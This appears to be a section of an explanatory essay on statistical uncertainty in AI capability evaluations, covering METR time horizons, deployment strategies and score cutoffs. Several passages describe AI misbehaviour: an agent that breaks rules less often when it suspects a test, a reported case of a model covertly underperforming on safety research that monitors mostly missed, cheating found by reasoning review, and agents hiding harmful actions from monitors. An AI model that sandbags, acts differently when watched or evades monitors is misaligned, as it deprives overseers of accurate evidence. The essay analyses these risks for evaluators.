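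METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling families of tasks, tasks within each family and attempts at each task, then refitting the curve. This accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could matter much more, since one as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more robust than any single estimate, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

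The shape of the curve is another assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without requiring difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

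On November 20, 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

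Performance on real work also seems to lag well behind benchmark horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because the OpenAI tasks depend on context that METR deliberately leaves out of its own. But most paid work also depends on such context, which is part of Naam's point.

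### What more runs of the same test cannot reveal

A poor prompt, a missing tool or an unsuitable scaffold lowers the score in every run, as Devstral-2's results showed. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the agent had enough tokens. These steps help, but they can only raise the estimate of what the agent can do. They can't rule out that a more skilled user could get better results from it.

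An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary sessions but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of the evaluator's runs. The measured rate will be about 0.5%. Ten thousand runs would reduce the standard error to 0.07 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be a tenth of the rate in ordinary sessions. The evaluator needs tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, or records of real use to compare with the test results.

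Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case, because the agent produces the misleading evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model lacked the ability, and repeating the runs would have made the evaluator more confident in that mistake.

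Evaluators can look for other signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge.

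### Three responses to uncertainty

A developer that can't tell whether an agent has a dangerous capability can keep testing, assume the capability is present and add safeguards, or release the agent in stages and watch what happens.

Testing is best when a feasible test could settle the question and waiting has few drawbacks. It also avoids adding unnecessary safeguards to harmless agents. METR's standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and one or two weeks, which is short compared with a product's life. But for some capabilities no feasible test is conclusive, and if a developer keeps testing, a newer model may replace the one being tested.

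Assuming the capability is present makes most sense when the harm would be severe and the safeguards are fairly cheap. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. Safeguards costing $20 million would prevent 80% of that harm. Their expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $80 million, four times their cost, even though the agent probably lacks the capability. They would be worth having at any probability above 2.5%.

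In the same example, a perfect test would be worth at most $18 million, since it would save the $20 million in the 90% of cases where the agent is harmless. The developer should therefore add the safeguards if a test costs more than that or can't bring the probability below 2.5%. This reasoning supports what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, if their safeguards work. If determined users can get around them, the assumed 80% is too high, and the developer may have to hold the agent back. Safeguards also inconvenience people, such as vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

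A staged release gives evidence that no laboratory test can, because real customers make requests that the test designers did not think of. It works best when failures are visible and reversible, such as a wrong booking that the company can refund. If a developer releases an agent to a small group and sees no serious incidents in 10,000 sessions, it can be 95% confident that the serious incident rate is below about three in 10,000.

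A bound of three incidents in 10,000 sessions does little to rule out a catastrophe, since a full release with 10 million sessions could still bring 3,000 incidents. The early users may also be unrepresentative, because someone planning an attack could wait for wider access. And if the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't recall them when monitoring reveals a problem.

Developers can combine the responses. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do research in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic assumes danger in the version it releases to the public, and limits the other to a smaller group whose identity it knows.

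### Opposite defaults for usefulness and danger

The same test result can justify a low estimate of an agent's capability for one decision and a high estimate for another. Suppose an agent passes four of ten difficult laboratory-planning tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69% for its success rate. A drug company that wants to rely on the agent should plan on a success rate near 17%, because if it overestimates the agent, it will pay for work that someone has to redo. A developer worried about misuse should plan on a rate near 69%, since it may otherwise release an agent that helps someone make a weapon.

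Each is guarding against the mistake that would be worse for it, so they don't disagree about the evidence. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 places the burden of proof the same way, since it requires stronger safeguards until the company shows that the model is well below the threshold.

Recent evidence about usefulness supports the cautious default for buyers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. But an agent that can't replace an employee could still be dangerous, because it might give someone the one piece of help they lacked, and that person could check its work and try again.

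A company that uses one model to monitor another should assume the low end of the estimated range for the monitor's ability to catch harmful actions and the high end for the agent's ability to hide them.

### Safety margins and score cutoffs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar allowance. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to add a safety margin when they compare a model with that level. The margin has to allow for capabilities that may improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people may get around. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two signatories could choose very different ones.

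The US draft guidance NIST AI 800-2 has a narrower purpose. It covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks, and recommends that evaluators measure and disclose uncertainty. Like NIST AI 800-3 on statistical models, it is a guide to measurement, and it leaves users to decide whether a result is good enough.

Some organisations use a plain score cutoff instead. Suppose a company deploys any agent that scores at least 80%.

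| Agent | Passes | Score | 95% interval | Decision under the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% | Deploy |
| B | 790 of 1,000 | 79% | 76% to 81% | Hold back |

The company deploys agent A, whose success rate could be as low as 64%, and holds back agent B, which almost certainly succeeds more than three-quarters of the time. In a 20-run test, an agent that succeeds only 70% of the time would have about a 24% chance of meeting the cutoff. In using this cutoff, the company also assumes that the grader is correct, although OpenAI's audits found that about 30% of the tasks in one popular benchmark were broken.

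A cutoff is still reasonable for low-stakes work. It takes little effort to apply, is easy to understand, and stops a team from lowering its standard after a disappointing score. The company could keep most of that simplicity by applying the 80% cutoff to the lower end of the interval, much as the release gate does with its 2% limit. For a dangerous capability, it would apply the limit to the upper end and set that limit low enough to allow for any capability the test failed to reveal.
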